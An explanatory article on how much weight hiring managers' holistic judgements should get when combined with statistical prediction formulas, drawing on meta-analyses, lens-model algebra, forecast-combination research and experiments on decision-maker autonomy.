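# How much weight people keep for their own judgement when it is combined with a statistical model in hiring, and what that means for human oversight

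## How information about applicants becomes a prediction

Personnel selection is how an employer chooses the applicants who are likely to do a job well. Employers cannot observe future performance, so they collect evidence that bears on it, such as ability tests, personality questionnaires, interviews and work histories. They then turn this evidence into one prediction per applicant. A manager can make the prediction using their own judgement, a formula can calculate it, or the employer can combine the two predictions, giving each a weight. The weight given to the manager's prediction affects how accurate the final prediction is, and it matters for rules that require a human to oversee automated hiring.

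*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five invented applicants for a middle-management job. Every score runs from 1 to 5. Applicant 5 has a 5 on a cognitive ability test, a 5 for conscientiousness on a personality questionnaire, a 4 on biodata (a scored inventory of a person's background) and a 3 from a structured interview. These add up to 17, the highest total of the five. The manager's overall impression of the same applicant is only 2.5, perhaps because the manager remembered the lukewarm interview more vividly than the two top test scores.

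| Applicant | Ability test | Conscientiousness | Biodata | Interview | Sum of the four | Manager's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 13.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 2.5 |

The manager's rating is a holistic prediction: a person combines the information mentally, without a formula. The sum is a mechanical prediction: the same explicit formula or algorithm is applied to every applicant. (Older works write "clinical" for holistic and "actuarial" or "statistical" for mechanical.) The two differ only in how the information is combined. An interview rating can go into a formula even though it is partly subjective. Meijer and colleagues point out that a manager who can give good reasons for an overall rating has still made a holistic prediction.

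### What a validity coefficient means

To find out which kind of prediction is better, researchers compare their predictive validity, which is the correlation between predictions made at selection and performance measured later, often as a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means that the predictions have no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means that performance rises with them in a perfect straight line. Typical validities for predicting job performance are .28 for experts and .44 for formulas.

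Squaring those numbers gives the share of the differences in performance that the predictions account for, about 8% and 19%. These shares make the predictions sound less useful than they are for choosing between applicants. If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, an employer who picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher prediction will get the better performer 50% of the time at a validity of 0, about 59% at .28 and between 64% and 65% at .44. Any single choice is still uncertain, but the difference adds up over many hires. An employer who hires the 30% of applicants with the highest predictions gets people who perform on average 0.32 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants at a validity of .28, and 0.51 above it at .44.

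### Experts against formulas

The two validities come from Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), a meta-analysis of 17 studies with 25 separate samples of workers and students. Each study compared a formula with experts who combined the same data to predict the same outcome. The experts knew the jobs and organisations in question. With one partial exception, they had all the information the formula used, and they often had more. The meta-analysis excluded formulas whose predictors researchers had picked after seeing which ones worked.

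Across nine samples, the average validity for predicting job performance was .44 for mechanical and .28 for holistic prediction, an improvement of more than 50%. Some of the formulas were regressions, whose weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample used to estimate them, so they predict less accurately for new people. The .44 is already corrected for this. Without any correction, the mechanical figure is .47. With the strictest correction, which estimates how well weights from one sample would predict in another, it is .40, and the advantage over holistic prediction falls to 43%.

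The formula had the higher correlation in all nine samples, but the gap ranged from .02 in one management assessment centre to .43 in a sample of only 35 people. The fairest comparisons are probably the five in which the formula was a plain sum or average with equal weights, because researchers had not fitted any weights that could inflate its correlation. In those five, the gap ranged from .07 to .12. An employer who replaces overall impressions with simple addition should perhaps expect a gain closer to .10 than to .16.

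The evidence for other outcomes also favours the formula, but less strongly. Kuncel and colleagues report .31 for the formula against .16 for the experts on performance in job training (two samples, 188 people), .58 against .48 on students' grades, and .42 against .36 on advancement at work. For academic outcomes other than grades, the figures were almost equal, at .47 and .46. The strictest correction removes the formula's lead for advancement and for these other academic outcomes, but never puts the experts ahead on average. Individual studies could still favour the experts. In one from 1964, with 38 students, faculty ratings scored .74 and the formula .54.

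Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for unreliable performance ratings or for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs because researchers can measure performance only among applicants who were selected. Both validities, .44 and .28, are therefore probably too low. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, have since argued that earlier meta-analyses corrected too much for range restriction, and that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than the field had thought. That revision does not directly lower the two validities, because Kuncel and colleagues made no such correction. The studies Kuncel and colleagues analysed date from 1943 to 2003 and used formulas such as sums, averages and regressions, so none of them tested anything resembling a current AI screening tool.

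The general pattern also holds outside hiring. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

### Why formulas predict better from the same data

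If both sides have the same data, the difference has to come from what people do with it. Kuncel and colleagues analyse this with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which a person views an uncertain outcome through a set of imperfect cues. The model splits the validity of a person's predictions, *r*, into parts:

*r* = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Rₑ is the validity of the best weighted sum of the cues. G is how closely the person's usual weighting of the cues matches that best weighting. Rₛ is consistency, or how closely the person keeps to their own weighting from one applicant to the next. C is valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses, such as an informative combination of traits.

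Suppose the best formula has a validity of .44. The manager's usual weights are nearly right (G = .9), but the manager applies them with only moderate consistency (Rₛ = .7) and has no extra insight (C = 0). The manager's validity is then .9 × .44 × .7, or about .28. Most of the loss in this example comes from inconsistency, because the manager gives more weight to the interview for one applicant and to the test for another.

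Earlier lens-model research, which Kuncel and colleagues review, typically puts C at or near zero. If these departures reflected real insight into the particular applicant, C would be well above zero, and the departures would be harmless or even useful. The same research finds that a formula built only from a judge's past ratings consistently predicts better than the judge does. Researchers estimate the judge's usual weights from those ratings and then apply them mechanically.

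Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, took this idea to an extreme by using a formula without sensible weights. They used records from a consulting firm whose doctoral-level psychologists had assessed candidates for management jobs at two companies. The psychologists rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including leadership, communication and motivation, and then formed an overall rating in their heads. Supervisors' ratings measured job performance.

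For each sample, a computer drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5 and applied the same set to every candidate. Yu and Kuncel repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, the computer drew new random weights for each candidate, so the weights were inconsistent across candidates as well as arbitrary. Yu and Kuncel also calculated the validity of a simple sum and of the best-fitting regression weights.

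| Validity for job performance | Company A, financial services (231 candidates) | Company B, food retailer, 1980–1988 (195) | Company B, 1989–1999 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Simple sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Random weights, same for all (mean) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Experts' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (mean) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
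| Share of same-for-all random sets that beat the experts | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At Company B, every one of the 10,000 random sets of weights predicted performance better than the psychologists did, as long as the computer used the same set for every candidate. The psychologists did hardly better than weights that changed at random from candidate to candidate. At Company A, they clearly beat the changing weights and trailed the consistent random weights by a trivial .01. Inconsistency therefore reduces accuracy more in some settings than in others, but two companies are too few to show why.

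The random weights did well because they were all positive, so a better rating on any dimension always raised a candidate's score, and changing the weights in such a sum matters little while their signs stay right. The formulas still depended on the psychologists' skill in rating candidates, but the psychologists combined those ratings badly. Yu and Kuncel calculated and tested the best-fitting weights on the same candidates, so those weights look better than they would in practice. Each sample also pools between 23 and 30 assessors, most of whom assessed too few candidates for a reliable figure of their own, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency lies within one person and how much between colleagues who weight things differently.

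### Mixing the two predictions

An employer does not have to pick one method and discard the other. Write H for the person's holistic prediction and A for the algorithm's, both on the same scale. The combined prediction P is

P = wH + (1 − w)A

where w, the person's own weight, runs from 0 (the algorithm alone) to 1 (the person alone). For the five invented applicants, let A be the average of the four scores. Applicant 5 then has an A of 4.25 and an H of 2.5. If the manager's rating enters as a fifth score that counts as much as each of the others, w is .2 and P is .2 × 2.5 + .8 × 4.25 = 3.9, still the best of the group. Applicant 5 stays in front for any w below .5. At exactly .5, applicants 1, 2 and 5 tie at 3.375, and once w passes .5 the job goes to applicant 2, whose test scores are unremarkable but whom the manager likes.

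The w in the formula is a nominal weight. The effective weight also depends on how widely each set of predictions is spread. For example, a manager who gives everybody a 3 has no influence on the ranking at any w below 1. The effect of w on predictive validity depends on the quality of H and how much H overlaps with A.

Setting w is one of four kinds of control that a person can have over the result. Meijer and colleagues use the term mechanical synthesis for entering one's own rating into the formula. The manager's opinion then has the same weight for every applicant. In their reading of the older literature, this generally neither improves nor harms decisions unless the holistic rating gets a high weight.

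A person can also choose the predictor weights and leave out his or her overall impression. This is called a self-designed algorithm, whereas a prescribed algorithm is fixed by someone else and the decision-maker must apply it unchanged. In a self-designed algorithm, w is 0, but the person's views still shape A. In the tutorial's example, doubling the weight of the ability test and the interview lifts applicant 2 above applicant 4, while applicant 5 remains first. Meijer and colleagues justify the extra weight on ability with research showing that such tests predict performance strongly. However, structured interviews may be the stronger predictor, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists. Misjudging the weights usually makes little difference, since expert weights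 and equal weights tend to give very similar results.

In holistic adjustment, by contrast, the person sees the algorithm's prediction and then changes it case by case. Suppose the manager adds two points to applicant 1 for a useful skill that the procedure did not assess. Applicant 1's total rises from 15 to 17, level with applicant 5, who may have the same skill without the manager having noticed. No single w describes such adjustments, and they can bring back the inconsistency that the formula had removed. Meijer and colleagues hypothesise that decision-makers will accept this procedure more readily than a pure formula but predict less accurately with it. A German-language article, *Valide und ethische Personalauswahlentscheidungen* (2025), nonetheless counts adjustment among the approaches that lead to better decisions than holistic combination, along with designing the rule and including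 a holistic prediction in it.

Finally, the manager may be free to decide whether to use the algorithm at all. In the equation, w is then 0 when the manager follows the algorithm and 1 when the manager ignores it. If that choice changes from applicant to applicant, people competing for the same job are no longer judged by the same method. If the manager always ignores the algorithm, its validity makes no difference to who gets hired. Kuncel and colleagues similarly argue that an individual test, however valid, is unlikely to improve decisions if the people making them dislike the test.

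## How the weight given to human judgement changes the accuracy of the result

An employer who enters the manager's overall rating into the formula has to choose a value for w. Three correlations determine how accurate the mix is: the validity of the manager's predictions (rH), the validity of the algorithm's (rA), and the correlation between the two sets of predictions across applicants (rHA). The manager's predictions are interchangeable with the algorithm's when rHA is 1 and have no linear relationship with them when it is 0.

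### The validity of a mixed prediction

The calculation is simplest on a standard scale, where H, A and later performance each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the covariance of two variables is the same as their correlation. The mix P = wH + (1 − w)A therefore has a covariance with performance of w·rH + (1 − w)·rA, which is a weighted average of the two validities. The variance of P is w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)·rHA. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of P gives the validity of the mix:

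R(w) = [w·rH + (1 − w)·rA] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)·rHA]

The numerator cannot exceed the better of the two validities. Any gain from mixing must come from the denominator, which drops below 1 when the person and the algorithm disagree about some applicants, because some of their errors then cancel. If rHA is 1, the denominator is 1 and mixing only weakens the better prediction.

Giving the person a small share raises R only if rH is greater than rA·rHA (the slope of R at w = 0 is rH − rA·rHA). To see why, imagine a manager whose ratings are just the algorithm's predictions with random noise added. Those ratings would have a validity of rA·rHA, all of it due to the algorithm. A real manager has to do better than this imaginary one to improve the mix. When rHA is below 1, the best own weight is

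w* = (rH − rA·rHA) / [(rH + rA)(1 − rHA)]

The lens model leads to the same condition. Suppose the algorithm is the best weighted sum of the cues and the person has no valid knowledge beyond it (C = 0). Then rHA equals G × Rₛ, rH equals rA × G × Rₛ, and w* is zero, even if the person usually weights the cues very sensibly. For w* to be positive, the person must know something valid that the algorithm does not capture, or the algorithm's weights must be less than optimal.

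### A worked example

The average validities for job performance are .44 for the formula and .28 for the experts. If rHA is .50, a manager who merely copied the formula with noise would have a validity of .44 × .50 = .22. The experts' validity is .06 higher than that, so w* is .06 / (.72 × .50), or about .17.

| Own weight (w) | Validity of the mix | Mean performance of hires, in standard deviations above the average applicant | Hires who perform better than the average applicant |
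|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (algorithm alone) | .440 | 0.77 | 80% |
| .17 (best) | .445 | 0.78 | 80% |
| .31 (same as algorithm alone) | .440 | 0.77 | 80% |
| .50 | .416 | 0.73 | 78% |
| .70 | .369 | 0.65 | 75% |
| 1 (person alone) | .280 | 0.49 | 69% |

The two right-hand columns are for an employer who hires the 10% of applicants with the highest combined predictions. On a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Applicants whose prediction is one standard deviation higher perform, on average, R standard deviations better, so the hires' average performance is R × 1.755 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. For the algorithm alone, that is 0.44 × 1.755, or 0.77 standard deviations.

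At the best weight, the manager's judgement adds about 0.01 standard deviations to the performance of the average hire, while a weight of .70 lowers it by about 0.12. The choice of w makes almost no difference between 0 and .31, which agrees with what Meijer and colleagues report about mechanical synthesis. If the assumed overlap is about right, an employer who wants managers to have a say can therefore give them a fifth or a quarter of the weight with almost no loss of accuracy.

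The conversion assumes that the employer hires strictly from the top of the list and uses a compensatory system, in which a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. The formula for R(w) no longer applies if the employer uses a series of hurdles instead, for example an algorithm that screens everybody and a manager who then chooses among those who pass. According to Iowa State University's *Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, hurdles can save money because only applicants who pass the early stages go through the expensive ones, but a compensatory system often keeps more information and yields better performers.

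### How much depends on the assumed numbers

The overlap of .50 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The next table varies the overlap first, then the validities.

| Algorithm's validity | Person's validity | Overlap (rHA) | Best w | Validity at best w | w above which the mix is worse than the algorithm | Validity at w = .50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .44 | .28 | .30 | .29 | .467 | .53 | .447 |
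| .44 | .28 | .50 | .17 | .445 | .31 | .416 |
| .44 | .28 | .64 | 0 | .440 | 0 | .398 |
| .40 | .28 | .50 | .24 | .411 | .44 | .393 |
| .326 | .232 | .50 | .25 | .336 | .46 | .322 |

When the overlap is above about .64 (.28 divided by .44), the best own weight is negative. At an overlap of .70 it would be −.13, so applicants would lose points for a higher rating from the manager. Employers are unlikely to do that, so the sensible choice is to leave the rating out.

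The fourth row uses the strictest correction of the formula's validity. The last row uses simple averages across the five samples in which Kuncel and colleagues compared the experts with a plain sum or average. With the last row's validities, an equal split would have come within .004 of the formula alone, so the case against an equal split is weaker when the algorithm is simple addition than the main example suggests. The best weight for the person is below a third in every row.

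Unreliable performance ratings do not affect the best weight, w*, because they shrink both validities by the same factor, and w* depends only on the ratio of the validities and on the overlap. If supervisors' ratings had a reliability of .60, for example, correcting for it would raise both validities by 29% and leave w* at .17. Range restriction may affect w*, because hiring on one of the two predictions changes both the overlap and the validities among the people who remain.

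At the food retailer that Yu and Kuncel studied, the psychologists' overall rating could have improved on the simple sum of seven ratings only if the two had correlated below .48 in the first period and below .59 in the second. Correlations that low seem unlikely, because the psychologists formed the overall rating from the same seven ratings. At the financial services company, where the overall rating and the sum had almost equal validity, the overall rating could have helped at any correlation below .89.

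### Nominal and effective weight

All the calculations so far use predictions with equal spread, so the nominal and effective weights are the same. When the spreads differ, so do the two weights. If sH and sA are the standard deviations of the person's and the algorithm's predictions, the effective own weight is

w·sH / [w·sH + (1 − w)·sA]

When the model is a regression, the nominal and effective weights are likely to differ. A regression keeps its errors small by keeping its predictions close to the average, and the less it can predict, the closer they stay. With a validity of .44, and with performance measured in standard deviations, its predictions have a spread of only .44. A manager who uses the full width of the rating scale may produce predictions with a spread of 1. If the employer averages the two and describes the result as half human and half algorithm, the manager's effective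 weight is 1 / 1.44, or 69%, and the validity of the mix is .37 instead of the .416 that an equal split should give. To reach the best effective weight of .17, the employer would have to set the manager's nominal weight at about .08.

A common rating scale does not fully solve the problem. For the five invented applicants, the average of the four scores has a smaller spread (0.50) than the manager's ratings (0.58), because averaging evens out highs and lows. As a result, the manager's nominal weight of .20 is effectively .22. The difference is harmless here, but it grows if a manager often gives ones and fives.

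The usual remedy is to standardise both sets of predictions before combining them, but Meijer and colleagues point out that this may not be feasible with few candidates and no database of earlier scores. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a guide to testing applicants, warns against "unintentional weighting" and suggests adding up percentile standings. Percentiles give every set of predictions the same spread, but they keep only the order of the applicants, so an outstanding candidate may end up only one step above a very good one.

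### When equal weights do well

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined simple statistical models with managers' forecasts in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the model alone and the manager alone in all five. In tests on data the models had not been fitted to, it explained an average of 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. Blattberg and Hoch then assessed a simple rule that gives the model and the manager equal weight.

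Those two figures imply that the better single input already explained about 56% of the variation. In the hiring example, the algorithm explains 19%, and the best possible mix adds half a percentage point. A manager's judgement can add much more in one setting than in another, so the 50–50 rule for sales forecasts does not necessarily apply to job applicants.

*Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) tested the rule on a larger scale, using monthly sales of individual pharmaceutical products. A statistical package at the firm's headquarters made forecasts from past sales alone. About fifty experts in 37 countries received these forecasts and then made their own. For each country and each of 12 forecast horizons, 444 cases in all, the researchers tried 21 weights between 0 and 1 and kept the one that gave the smallest error. A mix was best in 89% of cases, the model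 alone in 6% and the expert alone in 5%. The best weights averaged about .50 but varied widely between experts.

The 89% is probably too high, because the researchers chose each weight after seeing the sales they were trying to predict. The average weight near .50 is also easier to explain for drug sales than for hiring, because the model used only past sales, while the experts could use anything they knew about their local market. The experts in the hiring meta-analysis mostly had the same data as the formula.

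In the sales data, equal weights worked best where the two forecasts often fell on opposite sides of the true figure, which forecasters call bracketing. Suppose a manager predicts that an applicant's later performance will be 2.5, the algorithm predicts 3.5, and the true figure is 3. The average of the two predictions is exactly right. If the manager had predicted 4.5, both predictions would have been too high, and their average of 4 would have been less accurate than the algorithm's prediction. Bracketing occurred in only about 27% of the sales forecasts at short horizons. At seven of the 12 horizons, the best weight was closer to equal (.50) for experts whose forecasts bracketed the true figure more often.

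A constant bias matters less in hiring than in sales. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* raises the question of why an average can work when experts' forecasts tend to be biased. A sales manager who is always too optimistic causes a firm to overstock, but if the same hiring manager rates every applicant one point too high, the order of the applicants doesn't change.

Under the formula, the best weight for human judgement is exactly .50 when the person and the algorithm have equal validity, whatever the overlap between them. When their validities differ, an equal split is more accurate than the algorithm alone only if (rH + rA)² is greater than 2(1 + rHA)·rA², where rH is the person's validity, rA is the algorithm's and rHA is the overlap. If the algorithm's validity is .44 and the person's is .28, the overlap must be below .34. If the overlap is .50, the person's validity must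 be at least .32 for the same algorithm.

Research on test batteries reaches similar conclusions. Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity*, showed that adding a second valid predictor with equal weight can lower validity. According to Meijer and colleagues, this can happen when one predictor is strong, the others are relatively weak and all of them correlate fairly strongly with each other. A good algorithm's prediction and the judgement of a manager who looks at the same file come close to meeting these conditions. Murphy (2019), in *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity*, generalised the result and emphasised the trade-off between a predictor's validity and its correlation with the other predictors. The comparison of rH with rA·rHA above reflects the same trade-off.

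The choice of weights makes little difference when several correlated tests are combined, but it can matter more when there are only two inputs. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) uses a theorem by the statistician Wilks to argue that, under common circumstances, different weights produce nearly the same ranking. The validity of any mix equals the validity of the best mix times the correlation between the two. In the worked example, the half-and-half mix correlates .93 with the best mix, and the mix with an own weight of .70 correlates .83 with it. Both mixes rank candidates much as the best mix does, but the second loses about a sixth of the best mix's validity.

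### Estimating the weight from few cases

Few employers have enough records to estimate the best weight from their own data, which would avoid all these assumptions. With the correlations of the worked example and performance data on 100 people, the estimate of w* has a standard error of about .20. The true value is .17, but the employer could easily get an estimate anywhere between −.2 and .6. With 400 people the standard error is still .10, and it takes around 600 to be reasonably sure that the best weight is above zero. These figures assume a random sample of applicants, whereas employers have performance data only on the people they hired.

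Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain why estimated weights so often do worse than a simple average. The standard theory derives the best weight as if it were a known number. In practice the weight is an estimate with an error of its own, and this error carries over into the combined forecast. In the simplest case, where the estimated weight is independent of the two forecasts, the extra variance is

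var(w) × var(y₁ − y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the forecasts. An uncertain weight therefore does most damage when the two forecasts are far apart. Equal weights avoid this extra variance completely, so they can beat an estimated weight even when they are not the true optimum. Claeskens and colleagues judge forecasts by their squared error and not by correlation, but the same reasoning applies to the ranking of applicants.

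The employer should therefore fix the weight in advance, though not necessarily at .50. Any fixed weight has the advantage that Claeskens and colleagues describe. In the worked example, the validity of the mix barely changes between 0 and .31, so giving one's own judgement a fixed weight of .10 or .20 risks very little, while .50 predictably lowers validity. Kuncel and colleagues recommend that employers with few cases base the weights of individual predictors on published meta-analyses or expert judgement, preferably pooled from several experts.

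### What a constant weight assumes

A constant w gives the manager's opinion the same weight whether the manager spent two hours with an applicant or ten minutes. This is efficient if the manager's judgement is about equally informative for every applicant, or if nobody can tell in advance when it is better. If one manager's ratings are more valid than another's, using the same w for both gives too little weight to the first manager's ratings and too much to the second's.

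Varying the weight from one applicant to the next also reduces accuracy. Suppose a manager accepts the algorithm's prediction for half the applicants and substitutes their own for the other half, with no skill in choosing which half. The manager's average weight is .50, as in the equal split, but the validity is .36 instead of .416, because each applicant gets only one of the two predictions and their errors cannot cancel. As the manager intervenes more often, the validity falls in a straight line from .44 to .28 and never exceeds the algorithm's.

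Switching or adjusting can improve accuracy only if people know when to do it, and the evidence from economic forecasting is mixed. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared forecasts from three unadjusted models with those of four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, with important exceptions. Van Dijk and Franses (2019), drawing on later research, report that forecasts adjusted by experts are often no better than the model's.

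The formula also treats H as the person's own prediction, but it may not be if the manager has already seen the algorithm's prediction. Meijer and colleagues note that a calculated score anchors the judgement that follows. Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts*, distinguish experts who take the model's forecast as an input from experts who ignore it. Small differences between the expert's forecast and the model's can be a sign that the expert used the model's forecast, and smaller differences were associated with smaller errors.

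The expert may have contributed nothing to such an improvement. Suppose the manager in the worked example sees the algorithm's prediction and moves exactly halfway towards it. The validity of the manager's rating rises from .28 to .416, and its overlap with the algorithm rises from .50 to .87. The rating now looks almost as accurate as the algorithm's prediction, but the best possible mix of the two still has a validity of .445, because the manager has added no new information. If the employer then averages the revised rating with the algorithm's prediction, only a quarter of the result is the manager's original judgement. The manager may also rely on the algorithm and stop looking for other information. The overlap then rises because the manager has less independent information to add. The employer can distinguish these cases only if the manager records a rating before seeing the algorithm's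 prediction.

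## What hiring decision-makers do when they can shape the formula

The accuracy of a mixed prediction depends on how much weight the manager's own judgement gets, so it matters what weight managers choose when they can. An experiment could measure this by having participants rate a set of applicants, then choose a single weight for their ratings that the formula applies to every applicant. The researchers could then report the average weight and its spread, how many participants gave their own ratings more than half the weight, how many gave them none, and how valid the combined predictions were.

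Nobody seems to have published an experiment that reports how much weight managers give their own ratings in a formula, so there is no evidence on whether most of them would accept a fifth or insist on more than half. Relevant data may exist in a thesis or an unpublished file. The procedure, mechanical synthesis, is not new. Meijer and colleagues and *Valide und ethische Personalauswahlentscheidungen* discuss it.

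Studies of advice measure how far people move from a first estimate after seeing a recommendation, one case at a time, so they do not fill this gap. A manager who moves halfway towards the algorithm's recommendation for one applicant has not agreed to a weight of .50 for all the others.

Researchers have tested two kinds of control: decision-makers either choose the weights of the predictors (a self-designed algorithm) or change the algorithm's predictions one by one (holistic adjustment). Most of this work comes from a group at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands around the psychologists Marvin Neumann, Susan Niessen and Rob Meijer. Their experiments use simple formulas such as weighted sums and regressions, not AI screening tools.

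### Students predicting first-year grades

Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *The autonomy-validity dilemma in mechanical prediction procedures*, ran two preregistered studies, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting data. The 342 participants were students, and the task came from university admissions. Participants saw the high-school grades, admission test score and personal statement of real applicants from past years, and predicted each applicant's average first-year grade and chance of dropping out. The researchers could check the predictions because they already knew the applicants' actual outcomes.

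In the first study, 150 participants each judged five applicants and went through five procedures. They knew how well each of the three predictors forecast grades. A conference poster by the same researchers, *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, describes the procedures.

| Procedure | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| Holistic prediction | Predicted from an overall impression of the three predictors |
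| Individual weights | Gave each predictor a percentage weight, separately for each of the five applicants |
| General weights (self-designed algorithm) | Gave each predictor a percentage weight once, for all five applicants |
| Holistic adjustment | Saw a statistical model's prediction and changed it as much as they wanted |
| Prescribed algorithm | Imagined that the model would make the predictions and that they could not change them |

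In the procedure with individual weights, the weights can change from one applicant to the next, so it is not mechanical prediction even though it looks like a formula. The results were not promising, and Neumann and colleagues dropped this procedure from the second study, which had 192 participants. They also limited how far participants could adjust the model's predictions and told only a random half how valid the predictors were.

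In both studies, participants felt much less autonomous with the prescribed algorithm than with any other procedure. Compared with choosing general weights, the difference was 1.17 standard deviations in the first study and 1.35 in the second (by convention, 0.8 is large). Perceived autonomy hardly differed among the other procedures, so setting the weights once for all applicants felt about as free as judging each applicant separately, even though it left participants no influence on individual cases. Adjusting the predictions also remained appealing in the second study, where participants could change them only within limits.

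Participants were also more willing to use the procedures that left them some control. Their intention to use general weights exceeded their intention to use the prescribed algorithm by 0.54 standard deviations in the first study and 0.81 in the second.

The procedures differed much less in accuracy. According to the abstract of *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures*, general weights and holistic adjustment mostly gave slightly more valid predictions than holistic judgement. The model's unadjusted predictions always did better than the participants'.

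Information about the predictors' validity slightly improved the predictions of participants who chose general weights, but made no difference to those who judged holistically or adjusted the model. This is probably because people setting weights can use the information immediately, by giving the more valid predictor a higher percentage, while people judging in their heads would have to apply it again for each applicant.

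These studies provide better evidence on preferences than on accuracy. Five applicants are very few for estimating validity, because a correlation across five cases has a standard error of about .50 when predictions are unrelated to grades. Averaging over many participants removes some of this noise, but the studies could easily miss small real differences between procedures. The preference results have weaknesses too. Each participant went through every procedure, which made the contrast between procedures obvious, and participants only imagined using the prescribed algorithm.

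### People with hiring experience predicting job performance

The Groningen group's hiring experiment gives much clearer evidence on accuracy. In *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit 269 people with experience of hiring decisions. Budzynski's (2022) master's thesis on the same experiment, *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions*, describes the set-up in more detail.

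The participants predicted the job performance of 40 real applicants for airline ticket agent jobs. For each applicant, they had scores for general mental ability and conscientiousness, both from tests, and a line manager's rating from an unstructured interview. A supervisor had rated the applicants' overall performance three months into the job. The researchers drew the 40 from a set of 236 so that the correlations in the smaller group stayed within .015 of those in the full set.

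Each participant worked with only one of four procedures:

- In the holistic group, participants looked at the three scores and predicted each applicant's performance on a five-point scale.
- In the adjustment group, they also saw the prediction of a prescribed algorithm, for example 3.7, and could follow it or depart from it.
- In the self-designed group, they divided 100% among the three predictors. The resulting formula then made all the predictions, and they could not change them.
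- In the prescribed group, the formula gave 53% to the ability test, 28% to conscientiousness and 19% to the interview. These weights came from an earlier meta-analysis, and participants could change neither the weights nor the predictions.

In the self-designed group, the researchers standardized the three scores before applying the weights, so the weights each participant chose matched the scores' actual influence on the prediction. Participants in the self-designed and prescribed groups watched the formula make ten of the 40 predictions.

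Participants read at the start that such a formula predicts better than intuition and expertise, and that adjusting its predictions usually makes them less accurate, as earlier studies had found. They earned $3.65, plus a bonus of up to $5 for good predictions. In the table below, the average validities and their intervals come from Neumann and colleagues, and the other results come from Budzynski. The last column converts the validities using the same method as the comparison of experts and formulas, assuming bell curves.

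| Procedure | Participants | Average validity (95% interval) | Standard deviation across participants | Lowest and highest validity | Chance of picking the better of two random applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic prediction | 54 | .16 (.11 to .21) | .19 | −.27 to .42 | 55% |
| Holistic adjustment | 93 | .28 (.25 to .30) | .12 | −.20 to .44 | 59% |
| Self-designed algorithm | 79 | .31 (.30 to .32) | .04 | .19 to .37 | 60% |
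| Prescribed algorithm | 43 | .36 | 0 | same for all | 62% |

Adjusting the algorithm's predictions and designing one's own formula both led to much better predictions than holistic judgement and somewhat worse ones than the prescribed algorithm. Moving from holistic judgement to the prescribed algorithm raised validity by .20. Participants who adjusted predictions got 60% of that gain, and those who designed a formula got 75%. The .03 difference in validity between the two groups is small but statistically significant in Budzynski's analysis.

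The procedures differ more in their worst results. The least successful self-designed formula had a validity of .19, still above the average of the holistic group. In the adjustment group, at least one participant saw predictions with a validity of about .36 and changed them so much that the validity fell to −.20, meaning that the applicants they rated higher tended to perform worse.

Some participants beat the formula, but this is weak evidence of special talent. The best holistic judge reached a validity of .42 and the best adjuster .44. Random ratings of 40 applicants would produce correlations with a standard deviation of .16, not far below the .19 in the holistic group. If all 54 holistic judges had the same true validity of .16, the best of them could easily have reached .42 by luck alone. An employer who wanted to exempt talented judges from the formula would need to see them succeed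 again with other applicants.

Budzynski takes the result for self-designed formulas as a sign that people with hiring experience have some understanding of which predictors are valid. That may be right, but the experiment cannot establish it, because Yu and Kuncel's random weights also predicted well as long as they were positive and the same for every candidate. Participants who assign percentages that add up to 100 come close to meeting those conditions, whatever they know about ability tests. A comparison with equal weights would show how much their knowledge contributed.

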